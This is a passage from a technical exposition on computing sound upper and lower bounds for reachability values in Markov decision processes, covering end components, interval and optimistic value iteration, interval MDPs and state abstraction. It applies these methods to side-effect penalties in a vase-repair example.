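Iterating from above as well would expose the error, but only if the upper bound comes down. Take a state x where the agent may wait, which changes nothing, or gamble, which leads to the target half the time and to a dead end otherwise. The true value is 0.5. Each sweep updates the upper bound to

u(x) = max(u(x), 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 0) = max(u(x), 0.5),

so if u(x) starts at 1, it stays at 1 for ever. Every number from 0.5 to 1 satisfies the recursion for x. The true value is the smallest solution, whereas iteration from above converges to the largest.

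This happens because x is an end component. An end component is a set of states and some of their actions, where the actions never lead outside the set and the agent can use them to get from any state in it to any other. According to Brázdil and colleagues, end components are the only reason the two bounds may fail to meet.

Side-effect measures compare what the agent does with a no-op, and any state the no-op leaves unchanged is an end component. All four states in the repair model are end components for this reason. The same reasoning does not apply to a state with a vase moving along a conveyor belt, because the vase moves on even if the agent does nothing. Larger end components arise wherever the agent can move freely between states, as it can between A and B.

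End components also invalidate the check for a guessed lower bound, Tv ≥ v, because the false value v(x) = 1 satisfies it. The check for a guessed upper bound, Tv ≤ v, still works because the true values are the smallest solution of v = Tv.

### Interval iteration

Interval iteration removes the end components first and then iterates from both sides.

1. As with discounting, search backwards from the target and set both bounds to 0 in every state the search does not reach.
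2. Find the maximal end components, which are those not contained in a larger one, and collapse each into a single state. The new state keeps every action that may lead out of the component and drops the rest.
3. Iterate both vectors on the collapsed model, again starting from 0 and 1, until the gap is small enough.

Collapsing a component does not change any value, because the agent can reach any of its exits with certainty. Afterwards, no policy can avoid both the target and the states with value 0 forever, so the upper bound converges to the true value. In the gambling example, only the gamble remains, and the upper bound is 0.5 after one sweep.

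A program can find the components by splitting the graph into strongly connected sets, in which every state has a path to every other, and then deleting every action that may lead out of its set. It repeats both steps until no such actions remain. In the fragile version, A, B, C and D initially form one set. Repairing may shatter the vase, so the program deletes that action. C then has no path back to A, so the set splits into {A, B} and {C, D}, and the program deletes the action that breaks the vase. When the program collapses the components, it restores both deleted actions as exits.

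The state that replaces {C, D} has only one action, repairing, so the gap there is 0.99996^k after k sweeps. After about 328,000 sweeps, the gap falls below 2 × 10^-6, which puts the midpoint within 10^-6 of the true value. PRISM and Storm also needed roughly 300,000 iterations with this method in the example by Quatmann and Katoen.

Deflating, another method, handles end components without rebuilding the model. During every sweep, it lowers the upper bounds in each component to the value of the component's best exit. For partial exploration, Brázdil and colleagues collapse components as the program discovers them.

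Floating-point rounding can still make a sound algorithm return a wrong result. *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Hartmanns, 2021) gives an example in which Storm, with a sound algorithm selected, wrongly reports that a probability of 0.5 + 10^-18 is at most 0.5. The paper's remedy is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up.

### Sound value iteration

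In the fragile version, interval iteration uses hundreds of thousands of sweeps on identical repair attempts. Sound value iteration avoids this by computing what an endless series of attempts would achieve.

For a fixed policy, let x_k(s) be the probability of reaching the target from s within k steps. Let y_k(s) be the probability that after k steps the run is still undecided, having reached neither the target nor a state with value 0. Quatmann and Katoen prove that the true probability V(s) satisfies

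x_k(s) + y_k(s) · l_k ≤ V(s) ≤ x_k(s) + y_k(s) · u_k,

where l_k and u_k are the smallest and largest values of x_k(t)/(1 − y_k(t)) over all undecided states t. The formula requires y_k(t) < 1 for each of them.

The proof of the upper bound takes only a few lines. A run that is undecided after k steps is in some undecided state, and its chance of success from there is at most V_max, the highest value of any such state. For the state t that has this highest value,

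V_max ≤ x_k(t) + y_k(t) · V_max, and therefore V_max ≤ x_k(t)/(1 − y_k(t)) ≤ u_k.

The lower bound follows in the same way from the state with the lowest value.

In the collapsed fragile model, the component {C, D} is the only undecided state when A is the target. One sweep gives x_1 = 0.00003 and y_1 = 0.99996, so x_1/(1 − y_1) = 0.00003/0.00004 = 0.75, and both bounds are exact after one sweep instead of 328,000. The paper includes a Markov chain with three undecided states, on which the method takes three iterations. *Sound Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (2025) gives an example where this method takes one iteration and ordinary two-sided iteration takes 682.

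When the agent can choose between actions, the best policy for the first k steps depends on the value assigned to undecided runs. The agent should avoid dead ends if that value is high, but a quick chance at the target may be better if it is low. The algorithm therefore computes a decision value, below which some other action might become preferable, and never lowers u_k below it. In one of the paper's examples, the true value is 0.5, but the ratios alone would give an upper bound of 0.29. The decision value keeps the bound at 0.75 at that stage.

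On 130 benchmark instances, sound value iteration was about 20 per cent faster on average than interval iteration. It never needs more iterations than interval iteration if both start from the same bounds. However, it is hard to implement. Hartmanns and Kaminski report that the published algorithm omits edge cases, which initially caused wrong results or divergence on a few benchmarks.

### Optimistic value iteration

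Ordinary value iteration often stops close to the true value, but without a proof that it is close. Hartmanns and Kaminski developed optimistic value iteration to try to provide that proof.

1. Run ordinary value iteration from below until the values change by less than a threshold α.
2. Guess an upper vector by adding the tolerance ε to every value above 0, up to a maximum of 1.
3. Apply the update to the guess. If no entry rises, the guess is a sound upper bound and the program stops.
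4. If every entry rises or stays the same, or if a lower value overtakes its guess, reject the guess, reduce α to half or less, and return to step 1. If some entries rise and others fall, keep the falling ones and repeat step 3, up to a fixed number of times.

In the collapsed fragile model, with α and ε both starting at 10^-6, the first guess at {C, D} is 0.725001. The update raises it, so the program rejects it. If α is halved after each rejection, the sixteenth guess succeeds, after about 345,000 sweeps. That is slightly more than interval iteration needs, but almost all of these sweeps update one vector instead of two.

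The method sometimes works without collapsing end components. In the gambling example, the lower value is 0.5 after one sweep, the guess is 0.500001, and the update leaves the guess unchanged, which proves the bound immediately. But in the fragile version, skipping the collapse can make the program run forever. State D is one step further from A than C is, so its lower value and its guess are slightly below C's. Since the agent can walk from D to C, the update raises D's guess to match C's, and the check fails. C's guess cannot fall, because the agent can wait there. In exact arithmetic, every later guess fails for the same reason, unless the program updates C before D within each sweep.

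Hartmanns and Kaminski prove that the method terminates once the end components have been collapsed. They also give an example where it runs forever without this step, but they did not encounter such a case on any benchmark.

### Reported speeds and errors

In a 2019 preprint of *Optimistic Value Iteration*, the optimistic method usually took less than 50 per cent longer than ordinary value iteration. Given the same preprocessed models, it computed reachability probabilities faster than interval iteration and sound value iteration on all but six of 47 instances.

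A newer comparison, *The Revised Practitioner's Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms* (Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues, 2026), tested all the methods on 80 instances chosen for variety and found no clear winner. In the model checker Storm, optimistic and interval iteration each solved 77 instances. Switching to another model checker, mcsta, changed the running times about as much as switching algorithms did. The paper suggests that the earlier results may have reflected inefficient implementations of interval iteration or the choice of benchmarks.

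Ordinary value iteration was the fastest method, but it returned wrong results (relative errors above 0.001) on five instances in Storm and seven in mcsta. The sound methods made no such errors in Storm, but in mcsta optimistic iteration was wrong on two instances, interval iteration on 12 and sound value iteration on 13. The researchers attribute this at least partly to bugs in the code that collapses end components. They also found several models with end components on which optimistic iteration finished only after those components were collapsed. The benchmark set used in the earlier studies was unlikely to reveal either problem because, apart from targets and dead ends, it contained no end components with more than one state. Models for side-effect measures contain many end components, so the collapsing step needs especially careful testing.

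In theory, linear programming handles waiting without any collapse. A no-op adds only the constraint v(x) ≥ v(x), which always holds, and minimising the values selects the smallest solution. But the most successful solver in the comparison returned only 47 correct results. Hartmanns and colleagues found that both linear programming and policy iteration gave wrong answers in ordinary floating-point arithmetic on large enough models from a family designed to be difficult. Storm's exact arithmetic gave correct answers but took longer.

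### One computation per component

End components also reduce the number of targets for relative reachability, because the agent can get from any state in an end component to any other with probability 1. If the agent chooses at random among the actions that keep it in the component E, then from each state in E it has a positive chance of reaching a given target y in E within |E| steps. If δ is the smallest of these chances, the probability of missing y for k|E| steps is at most (1−δ)^k, which tends to 0 as k grows.

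Now let y and z be two states in E and x any state in the model. From x, the agent can go to z first and then to y, so

R(x;y) ≥ R(x;z) · R(z;y) = R(x;z).

Exchanging y and z gives the opposite inequality, so R(x;y) = R(x;z). All states in a component are therefore equally reachable from any given state x, and one computation is enough for all of them as targets. A similar argument shows that any given target is equally reachable from every state in the component.

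Write R(s;E) for the shared value. The undiscounted penalty is then

d_RR(s;s′) = (1/|S|) Σ_E |E| · max(R(s′;E) − R(s;E), 0),

where the sum runs over the maximal end components, and any state outside them counts as a set of its own. The factor |E| is necessary because the penalty averages over states, not components. If s and s′ are in the same component, the penalty is 0 and no iteration is needed.

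In the original repair model with p = 0.1, the agent can break and mend the vase forever, so all four states form one end component. All sixteen reachabilities are 1, and the penalty for breaking the vase is 0. With p = 0, the components are {A, B} and {C, D}. The agent can get from the first to the second but not back, so breaking the vase makes two of the four states unreachable and the penalty is 0.5. Neither case requires value iteration. The components depend only on which transitions are possible, so they are the same for p = 0.1 and p = 0.000001 and change only at p = 0.

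A larger example is the 10,000-state model with 100 arrangements of objects and 100 positions for the agent. If the agent can walk between all positions without disturbing anything, there are at most 100 components. We then solve for at most 100 targets instead of 10,000, and the table of reachabilities shrinks from 800 megabytes to at most 80 kilobytes. Without discounting, this grouping introduces no gap between the bounds, although grouping the same targets did with discounting.

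This saving disappears if moving is never entirely safe. Suppose every step has a one-in-a-million chance of knocking over a vase that nobody can mend. Walking may then lead out of the component, so each state with an intact vase forms its own component, in which the no-op is the only action certain to stay. Neighbouring positions still have almost equal reachabilities, but the program can no longer treat them as identical.

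### What changes with the target

The maximal end components and the collapsed model do not depend on the target, so a program needs to compute them only once. Hartmanns's pseudocode for interval iteration collapses the model inside each query, which would repeat the work for every target. To reuse the collapsed model, the program makes the component containing the new target absorbing, so that a run ends there. This only removes actions, so it cannot create new end components elsewhere.

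A new target requires a new backward search for states with value 0 and new lower and upper vectors. Sound value iteration also needs new step probabilities and decision values, and optimistic value iteration needs a new guess. If the transition probabilities change but none becomes zero or stops being zero, the components and the results of the graph searches remain valid, and only the numerical iteration must be repeated.

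Deterministic models need no numerical iteration because every undiscounted reachability is either 0 or 1. The penalty is the fraction of states that the agent can reach from the baseline but not from the current state, and the two forward searches that give the discounted penalty also find this fraction. In stochastic models, the same searches list the states whose reachability has fallen from a positive value to 0, but they cannot detect a partial fall, such as from 1 to 0.75.

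## Bounding values when transition probabilities are known only as intervals

All the bounds so far assume that the model's transition probabilities are exact, but designers rarely know them that precisely. They may know only that a repair succeeds with some probability p between 0.05 and 0.2, and a lower bound computed for p = 0.2 fails if the true p is 0.05. An interval MDP gives a lower and an upper limit for each transition probability, and algorithms can compute bounds that hold for every choice of probabilities within those limits.

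### Interval MDPs and the independence assumption

An interval MDP is like an ordinary MDP, except that it gives an interval instead of a single number for the probability p(z|x,a) of moving from state x to state z under action a. A distribution over next states is allowed if every probability lies in its interval. In the repair model, the probability p that a repair attempt succeeds lies in [0.05, 0.2] and the probability that it fails lies in [0.8, 0.95], and the two must sum to 1. An ordinary MDP is an interval MDP whose intervals all have zero width. Interval MDPs are a kind of robust MDP, and other robust MDPs can have sets of allowed distributions with different shapes.

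The standard algorithms assume (s,a)-rectangularity, which means that the probabilities for one state-action pair place no restriction on those for another. This assumption is often false. For example, ten vases of the same make probably share the same p. Ignoring such a link still gives sound bounds, though wider ones, because it only adds models to the allowed set.

Bounds can become much wider when an algorithm ignores links between transition probabilities. Suppose an agent has one attempt to mend a vase, and one glue works with probability x while another works with probability 1−x, where x is between 0.1 and 0.9. One of these probabilities is always at least 0.5, so the optimal probability of success is too. If the algorithm treats the two probabilities as independent, both could be 0.1, and the lower bound drops to 0.1. *Robust Markov Decision Processes: A Place Where AI and Formal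 Methods Meet* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example in which dropping the link lowers the guaranteed reward from 75 to 55. However, according to the same survey, even evaluating a fixed policy is NP-hard if arbitrary links are kept.

Assuming independence also has an advantage, because the worst case is then the same whether the probabilities stay fixed or change from step to step, according to Suilen and colleagues. If the glue dries out and repairs become harder, the bounds still hold as long as p stays in its interval.

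### The worst-case and best-case values

Write V_P^π(x) for the value of policy π from state x when the transition probabilities are P. An interval MDP has two optimal values:

V_low(x) = max over π of min over P of V_P^π(x), and

V_high(x) = max over π of max over P of V_P^π(x).

V_low is the best result that the agent can guarantee against the least favourable probabilities, and V_high is its best result under the most favourable ones. Let P* be the true probabilities, V*(x) the optimal value under them, and π_w a policy that attains V_low. Then

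V_low(x) ≤ V_P*^π_w(x) ≤ V*(x) ≤ V_high(x).

The first inequality holds because P* is one of the allowed choices in the minimum, the second because π_w is one of the policies available under P*, and the third because V_high maximises over both. A side-effect measure needs these bounds because reachabilities and optimal Q-values are defined by the best policy in the true model. The designer also gets π_w, a recovery policy that achieves at least V_low even if P* is unknown.

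With independent intervals, neither bound can be tightened without more information, because one allowed model has V_low as its optimal value and another has V_high. For reachability, the corresponding queries in the model checker PRISM are Pmaxmin and Pmaxmax, as its *Uncertain Models* manual page explains.

### The inner step

Value iteration needs one change. Instead of averaging the successors' values with known probabilities, the program must find the allowed distribution with the lowest average (for V_low) or the highest (for V_high). Sorting is enough:

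1. Sort the successors by their current values, lowest first for the worst case and highest first for the best case.
2. Give every successor its minimum probability.
3. Go down the list, raising each successor to its maximum, until the probabilities add up to 1.

Take three successors with values 1, 0.5 and 0. Their minimum probabilities add up to 0.4, which leaves 0.6 to distribute.

| Successor's value | Interval | Worst case | Best case |
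|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0.2, 0.6] | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | [0.1, 0.5] | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 0 | [0.1, 0.6] | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Average value | | 0.3 | 0.75 |

The remaining probability is 0.6. In the worst case, 0.5 of this goes to the successor with value 0, which reaches its maximum probability, and 0.1 goes to the successor with value 0.5. In the best case, 0.4 goes to the successor with value 1 and 0.2 goes to the successor with value 0.5.

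The procedure is correct because moving probability from a higher-valued successor to a lower-valued one always reduces the average, and after step 3 no such move is possible in the worst case. Ignoring the requirement that probabilities sum to 1, and multiplying the values by all the lower endpoints and then by all the upper endpoints, would give bounds of 0.25 and 0.85, which are sound but looser.

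Sorting also avoids having to check every corner of the polytope (a shape with flat sides) formed by the allowed distributions. An optimal distribution always lies at one of these corners, but there may be a huge number of them. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) gives a family of intervals for which 2k+1 successors produce (2k+1) times "2k choose k" corners. With 21 successors, a single action has about 3.9 million corners, whereas sorting 21 numbers takes almost no time.

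### Discounted values

With a discount factor below 1, almost everything from the case of known probabilities carries over. The worst-case and best-case updates are both monotone, and both shrink differences by a factor of γ per sweep. *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) notes that this holds even when some intervals have a lower endpoint of zero. To enclose the true value, a program needs only to update a lower vector with the worst-case probabilities and an upper vector with the best-case ones.

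The stopping rule has to change because the gap between these two vectors tends to V_high − V_low, not to 0. A program that waits for the gap to become small may run forever. In the repair model with p in [0.05, 0.2] and γ = 0.99, the lower vector at C is within 10^-6 of V_low after 223 sweeps and the upper vector is even closer to V_high, but the gap is still 0.12. More sweeps can't reduce it, though a narrower interval for p could. The program should therefore bound the computational error of each vector separately, either by γ^k after k sweeps or by γ/(1−γ) times the last change.

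Suilen and colleagues note that the standard linear program for V_low becomes a non-convex problem when transition probabilities are intervals, and general solvers handle such problems badly. V_high can be computed with an efficient linear program.

### The repair model with an uncertain p

The reachability ρ = γp/(1 − γ(1−p)) increases with p, so its bounds are its values at the endpoints of the interval for p. With γ = 0.99 and p in [0.05, 0.2], R(C;A) lies in [0.832, 0.952]. Reachability varies fairly little over this fourfold range of p because even at p = 0.05 the repair takes only 20 attempts on average. With p in [0, 0.001], R(C;A) lies in [0, 0.090].

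The attainable-utility reward of 1 per step for an intact vase behaves the same way. Its optimal value in C is 100ρ, which lies in [83.2, 95.2] for the first interval and [0, 9.0] for the second.

| Interval for p | γ_r = 0.9 | γ_r = 0.99 | γ_r = 0.999 | γ_r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0.05, 0.2] | [0.310, 0.643] | [0.832, 0.952] | [0.980, 0.995] | 1 exactly |
| [0.00001, 0.001] | [0.00009, 0.009] | [0.001, 0.090] | [0.010, 0.500] | 1 exactly |
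| [0, 0.001] | [0, 0.009] | [0, 0.090] | [0, 0.500] | [0, 1] |

For every discount factor below 1 in the table, the last two rows are nearly the same. Without discounting, they differ because reachability jumps at p = 0. If p is at least 0.00001, R(C;A) is exactly 1, but if p may be 0, the bounds are 0 and 1, which give no information.

### Why a lower endpoint of zero matters

A transition with a positive lower endpoint exists in every allowed model. If the lower endpoint is zero, the transition can be absent, so the allowed models have different transition graphs, and undiscounted reachability depends heavily on the graph. Here, A is reachable from C and D in every allowed model except the one with p = 0.

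The true value in the last row is either 0 or 1 if p is fixed, but it can lie in between if p may change between attempts. For example, if p starts at 0.001 and halves after every failure, the agent has about a 0.2 per cent chance of ever succeeding.

The constant-support assumption of Meggendorfer and colleagues rules this out by requiring all distributions allowed for an action to have the same possible successors. For intervals, this means in practice that every lower endpoint is positive unless both endpoints are zero. Bahmani and colleagues call such models stable, and Suilen and colleagues build the condition into their definition of an interval MDP. Under this condition, every allowed model has the same end components. A program can then search backwards from the target and collapse the components as it would with known probabilities, using the inner step only in the sweeps that follow.

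Without constant support, collapsing can produce a false lower bound. For example, two rooms might be joined by a door that opens with a probability between 0 and 0.5 at each attempt. Each room also has a one-way exit, which leads to the target with probability 0.3 from the left room and 0.8 from the right, and otherwise to a dead end. An agent in the left room can reach the better exit unless the door's probability of opening is 0, in which case only the worse exit is available. The worst-case values are therefore 0.3 for the left room and 0.8 for the right, but a program that collapsed the two rooms into one state would assign 0.8 to both.

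Meggendorfer and colleagues solve this problem in an appendix. In each sweep, their algorithm uses the current lower bounds to infer the least favourable probabilities, finds the sets of states where these would trap the agent, and reduces the upper bounds there to the value of the best exit. They prove that the bounds converge for interval models when the agent maximises total reward, which includes reachability. So a sound algorithm exists even with zero endpoints. It can't narrow the interval [0, 1] in the repair model, though, because 0 is the true worst case and 1 is the true best case.

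### Where the intervals come from

Most intervals come from data. Suppose 100 repair attempts produce ten successes. The Clopper–Pearson method, which uses the exact binomial distribution, gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about [0.049, 0.176] for p. If p lies in this interval and γ = 0.99, R(C;A) is between about 0.829 and 0.946.

Hoeffding's inequality is simpler and just as valid, but it gives [0, 0.236] for the same data, so R(C;A) could be anywhere from 0 to 0.959. The inequality subtracts the same margin whatever the estimate is, so for rare events the lower endpoint is often zero, even when the event has been observed. If p is constant, a single success proves that it is positive. A designer who cares about undiscounted reachability should therefore choose a method that gives a positive lower endpoint after any success.

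If every attempt has failed, no method can rule out a success probability of zero. Justifying the interval [0, 0.001] with 95 per cent confidence takes about 3,000 failures in a row, because 0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05. Collecting such data means breaking something 3,000 times, so designers will often have to rely on simulators or on limits that experts supply.

Transitions that never appear in the data are a more serious problem. A vase that has never shattered during a repair may still shatter one time in ten thousand, and a model that omits this possibility isn't sound. Bahmani and colleagues say that models learned by reinforcement learning are naturally stable because every observed transition has a positive estimated probability, but this doesn't cover unobserved transitions. The interval for an unobserved outcome should have a lower bound of 0 and a positive upper bound, unless the designer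 has another reason to rule the outcome out. Omitting such outcomes is especially serious when measuring side effects, which are often rare and irreversible.

The guarantee also depends on every interval containing the true value. The stochastic 10,000-state model has 120,000 transition probabilities, so if each interval has a 5 per cent chance of missing the true value, about 6,000 may be wrong. By the union bound, the chance that at least one interval is wrong is at most the sum of the individual chances. To ensure at least 95 per cent confidence overall, it is therefore enough for each interval to miss with probability at most 0.05/120,000, or about 4 × 10^-7.

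The correction only raises the number of samples needed per estimate about fourfold. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating one probability to within 0.05 takes 738 samples at 95 per cent confidence and 3,077 at the corrected level. The number of state-action pairs is a larger problem, because each of the 40,000 pairs needs its own samples, about 123 million in all. If a designer can justify using the same p in many states, pooling the data from those states greatly reduces this total.

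If all the intervals hold, every bound computed from them also holds, for all targets, auxiliary rewards and actions simultaneously. The bounds therefore have the same overall confidence as the intervals, 95 per cent in this example, without the further correction needed when the penalty is estimated from a random sample of targets.

Limits from experts have no such statistical basis, so a bound that uses them is guaranteed only if they are right. The risks of error still add up, so an expert who is 99 per cent sure of each of fifty limits may be only 50 per cent sure that all of them hold. Programs also produce intervals when they merge similar states, and those intervals are certain to hold if the original model is right.

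### Sound stopping without discounting

For undiscounted values, Meggendorfer and colleagues extended two-sided iteration to interval MDPs and many other robust MDPs. Their basic algorithm, for models with constant support, collapses the end components and then updates a lower and an upper bound on the same value, V_low, until the bounds are close. The gap between them therefore measures computation error, separately from model uncertainty. Their program uses optimistic value iteration instead.

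The paper's abstract says that the program solves models "with a million states in under a minute". The model behind this figure has 1.46 million states and took 32 seconds, but its uncertainty sets were not intervals. They were norm balls, which allow every distribution within a given distance of an estimate. The interval models in the paper were smaller and took longer:

| Model | States | Sound program | PRISM |
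|---|---|---|---|
| firewire | 46,878 | 78 s | 111 s |
| frozenlake | 22,500 | 52 s | 25 s |
| lake_swarm | 20,736 | 60 s | 68 s |
| brp | 217,155 | 88 s | 40 s |

These times are for a precision of 10^-6 and exclude building the model. The guarantee added little time, considering that the sound program keeps two bounds instead of PRISM's one.

A minute or so per value function is acceptable for attainable utility with thirty rewards. But relative reachability with a million targets would take almost two years at one minute per target. Even the brp model, with 217,155 targets at 88 seconds each, would take 221 days, and computing the best case as well as the worst would roughly double that. Sharing work between targets therefore matters at least as much here as it does with known probabilities.

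### Stopping rules in existing tools

Meggendorfer and colleagues also report that two existing tools for interval models, PRISM and IntervalMDP.jl, use unsound stopping rules. IntervalMDP.jl (Mathiesen, Lahijanian and Laurenti, *IntervalMDP.jl*, 2024) is a package for the Julia programming language, designed to run value iteration for reachability and discounted rewards quickly on ordinary and graphics processors. On the models compared, PRISM's answers agreed with the sound ones, so the criticism concerns the missing guarantee, not an observed error. IntervalMDP.jl ran out of memory while loading the models.

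The criticism of PRISM probably still applies. The main changes listed for PRISM 4.11, released in October 2026, include discounted rewards for ordinary MDPs but no new stopping rule for interval models. According to the manual page *Solution methods and options*, PRISM by default stops iterating when successive results differ by less than 10^-6, except in interval iteration. However, that page covers the core model types and refers readers elsewhere for interval models. The finding about IntervalMDP.jl dates from 2024, so users should check whether it applies to their version.

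If a program iterates from below and stops early, its result for V_low is still a sound lower bound, as with known probabilities. But its result for V_high may be too low, and using it as the upper bound on the baseline's reachability could make a harmful action look acceptable.

With discounting, users can correct the problem themselves by adding γ/(1−γ) times the largest change in the last sweep to the result for V_high. A tool that supports only undiscounted reachability for interval models can still compute discounted values if the user multiplies both endpoints of every interval by γ and adds a transition to a dead end with probability 1−γ to represent the random shutdown. The target keeps its value of 1.

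### A contraction factor that breaks the upper bound

Bahmani and colleagues propose two algorithms for stable interval MDPs. Both handle more complex requirements than reachability, such as repeatedly visiting one region while always avoiding another. They translate the requirement into an automaton that tracks progress towards meeting it, then combine the automaton with the model, which reduces the problem to reachability. The two algorithms had comparable running times on models of a drone and a spacecraft with up to 14.9 million transitions.

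Their value iteration keeps a lower and an upper vector. It multiplies the upper one by a factor α < 1 in every sweep to force the two vectors to meet, even when end components would otherwise hold the upper one in place. The program stops once the upper value is no greater than the lower value in every state.

The upper vector is not an upper bound on the undiscounted reachability, because multiplying by α in every sweep is the same as discounting. The vector instead bounds a discounted reachability, which can be far lower. In the fragile version of the repair model, the true R(C;A) is 0.75, but with α = 0.9999 the two vectors meet at roughly 0.32 after about 14,000 sweeps.

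The paper's theorem guarantees only that the returned value never exceeds the true worst-case value, and that it comes as close as desired if α is close enough to 1. It doesn't specify how close α must be for a given model. The result is therefore usable as a lower bound for the current state, but it could still be far below the true value even though the vectors have met. Since these models are stable, collapsing all the end components would let the upper vector converge without the factor.

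The other algorithm is exact, apart from rounding. It starts from any allowed probabilities, uses linear programming to compute the agent's optimal values under them, applies the inner step to find less favourable probabilities, and repeats. In the repair model with γ = 0.99 and p in [0.05, 0.2], it might start from p = 0.2 and obtain R(C;A) = 0.952. The inner step then switches to p = 0.05, which gives 0.832, and another round changes nothing.

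Interrupting this method is dangerous because every intermediate result is the optimal value in one allowed model, which is at least V_low and usually higher. In this example, a program that stopped after the first round would report 0.952 as the worst case. The older form of policy iteration, which improves the agent's policy and evaluates each policy against its least favourable probabilities, approaches V_low from below, so it can safely stop at any time.

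### Complexity and very large models

Known running-time guarantees are weaker for robust MDPs than for ordinary discounted ones, which linear programming solves in polynomial time. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (Pérez, 2026) studies the problem of deciding whether some policy has a worst-case value of at least a given threshold, for a class of models that includes interval MDPs. The problem is in NP because a program can check a proposed policy in polynomial time. Policy iteration takes polynomial time if the discount factor is fixed. A polynomial-time algorithm for the whole class with the discount factor as part of the input would also yield one for parity games, two-player games for which none was known when the paper appeared.

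Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs*, prove a stronger result for intervals that extend equally far on either side of an estimate, with one width per action. For a fixed discount factor, the number of arithmetic operations depends only on the numbers of states and actions, not on how many digits the probabilities have. They also found that an earlier claim of polynomial time was unproven, because the reduction behind it can create exponentially many actions, one for each corner of the set of allowed distributions.

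These results are reassuring about exact computation at moderate discount factors, but they treat the discount factor γ as fixed. Grand-Clément notes that the running time of most algorithms for discounted MDPs grows with 1/(1−γ), so these algorithms slow down as γ approaches 1.

If the model is too large to list, a program can search only the futures that start from the current state. Massas and Indelman (2026), in *Scalable Robust MCTS with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees*, build a tree of sampled futures and use the smallest and largest possible rewards to bound everything outside it. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent plans ten steps ahead, and the tree covers at least 95 per cent of the probability at every step under all the allowed models. The missing futures can then add at most 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 to a total that can be as high as 10. The program chooses the branches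 by sampling, but the bounds hold with certainty for the given model. For a fixed policy, they hold even when the uncertain probabilities are linked, if the program can solve the resulting optimisation problem.

The method covers a finite number of steps, so using it for discounted reachability requires adding the value of all later steps. At γ = 0.99, this added value becomes small only after hundreds of steps, and the full tree grows exponentially with depth. Tree search is therefore better suited to checking whether the agent can quickly undo an action than to bounding slow recoveries.

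## Shrinking the world model without losing soundness

An abstraction is a smaller model that treats groups of states, called blocks, as single states. With ten vases, the repair model has 2,048 states, but many differ in ways that have little or no effect on a given value. Merging such states can reduce the model to a few dozen blocks. The bounds stay sound if the smaller model allows for every difference between states in the same block.

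### Exact grouping

Suppose the ten vases are identical and the agent breaks or repairs one at a time. The vases can form 1,024 patterns of intact and broken, but there are only 11 possible counts of broken vases. Grouping states by this count and by whether the agent is at the shelf or away from it gives 22 blocks.

This grouping is a bisimulation, a partition in which any two states in the same block have the same reward (or, for reachability, both are targets or neither is). Every action available in one state must also have a counterpart in the other that leads to each block with the same total probability. For example, if vases 1 and 2 are broken in one state and vases 5 and 9 in another, repairing vase 1 in the first corresponds to repairing vase 5 in the second. Each repair has probability p of leading to the block with one broken vase.

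All members of a block then have the same value. If value iteration starts from a vector that is constant within each block, it stays that way after every sweep, because the members have matching actions. The limit is therefore constant within each block too, so solving the 22-block model gives exact values for all 2,048 states.

### How the target changes the grouping

A bisimulation for one target can fail for another. Let the target be the single state in which only the third vase is broken and the agent is at the shelf. The block with one broken vase and the agent at the shelf contains this target and nine non-target states, which violates the first condition. The program has to track the third vase separately from the other nine, which gives 2 × 10 × 2 = 40 blocks.

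For a target with k broken vases, the program needs to track how many of those k are currently broken and how many of the other 10−k are. This takes at most 72 blocks. Relabelling the vases in both the starting state and the target leaves reachability unchanged, so one target for each k and each agent position is enough. The 22 resulting models have 1,144 blocks in total and replace a table of 4.2 million reachabilities.

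Auxiliary rewards can allow coarser groupings. A reward for the number of intact vases works with the original 22 blocks, while a reward that depends only on the third vase needs just four blocks, because the other nine vases are irrelevant to it. Boutilier, Brafman and Geib (1998), in *Structured Reachability Analysis for Markov Decision Processes*, describe how a program can find such simplifications from a compact description of the model by deleting every variable that cannot affect the reward through any sequence of actions. Deleting variables doesn't help with a single target state, which specifies the condition of every vase.

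They also fix variables that cannot change from a known starting state. In their factory example, if there is too little material to make either of two parts, the agent can never assemble the product that needs both, and the planner can drop the variables for all three. For a side-effect penalty, a program must run this analysis separately for the current state and the baseline, because using up the material may itself be the side effect.

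### Approximate grouping with intervals

Real vases are rarely identical. If their repair chances all differ slightly, say between 0.19 and 0.20, no two patterns are exactly equivalent, so bisimulation doesn't shrink the model. An interval model can still group the patterns by count. Let p(b′|x,a) be the total probability of moving from state x into block b′ under action a. The interval for moving from block b to b′ under a runs from the smallest to the largest value of p(b′|x,a) over all states x in b.

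An abstract action may also stand for several original ones, such as repairing any of the broken vases, and the interval must then cover all of them. For an auxiliary reward, the lower bound uses the smallest reward in each block and the upper bound uses the largest.

The worst-case and best-case values of this model, V_low and V_high, enclose the true value of every member. To prove this for reachability, let v_k(x) be the value of x after k sweeps of ordinary value iteration on the original model. Let l_k(b) and u_k(b) be the worst-case and best-case values of block b after k sweeps on the interval model. All three start at 1 for the target, which must be a block of its own, and at 0 elsewhere. Suppose l_k(b) ≤ v_k(x) ≤ u_k(b) for every member x of every block b. Then, for x outside the target,

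v_(k+1)(x) = γ · max over a of Σ_z p(z|x,a) v_k(z)

≥ γ · max over a of Σ_b′ p(b′|x,a) l_k(b′)

≥ γ · max over a of min over q of Σ_b′ q(b′) l_k(b′) = l_(k+1)(b),

where q runs over the distributions that the intervals allow. The second inequality holds because the probabilities of x itself lie within the intervals. The same argument with a maximum over q gives v_(k+1)(x) ≤ u_(k+1)(b). Both inequalities survive in the limit, so V_low(b) ≤ V(x) ≤ V_high(b). The proof also covers γ = 1.

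For the ten slightly different vases at γ = 0.99, the reachability of "all intact, agent at the shelf" from "all broken, agent at the shelf" lies between 0.596 and 0.611. The program computes these bounds from 22 blocks.

Suppose a single vase can break in two ways, one with a repair chance of 0.2 and the other with 0.05. Merging the two broken states gives the repair model with p in [0.05, 0.2], which was solved in the previous section. At γ = 0.99, R(C;A) lies in [0.832, 0.952], and here the endpoints are the exact values of the two merged states.

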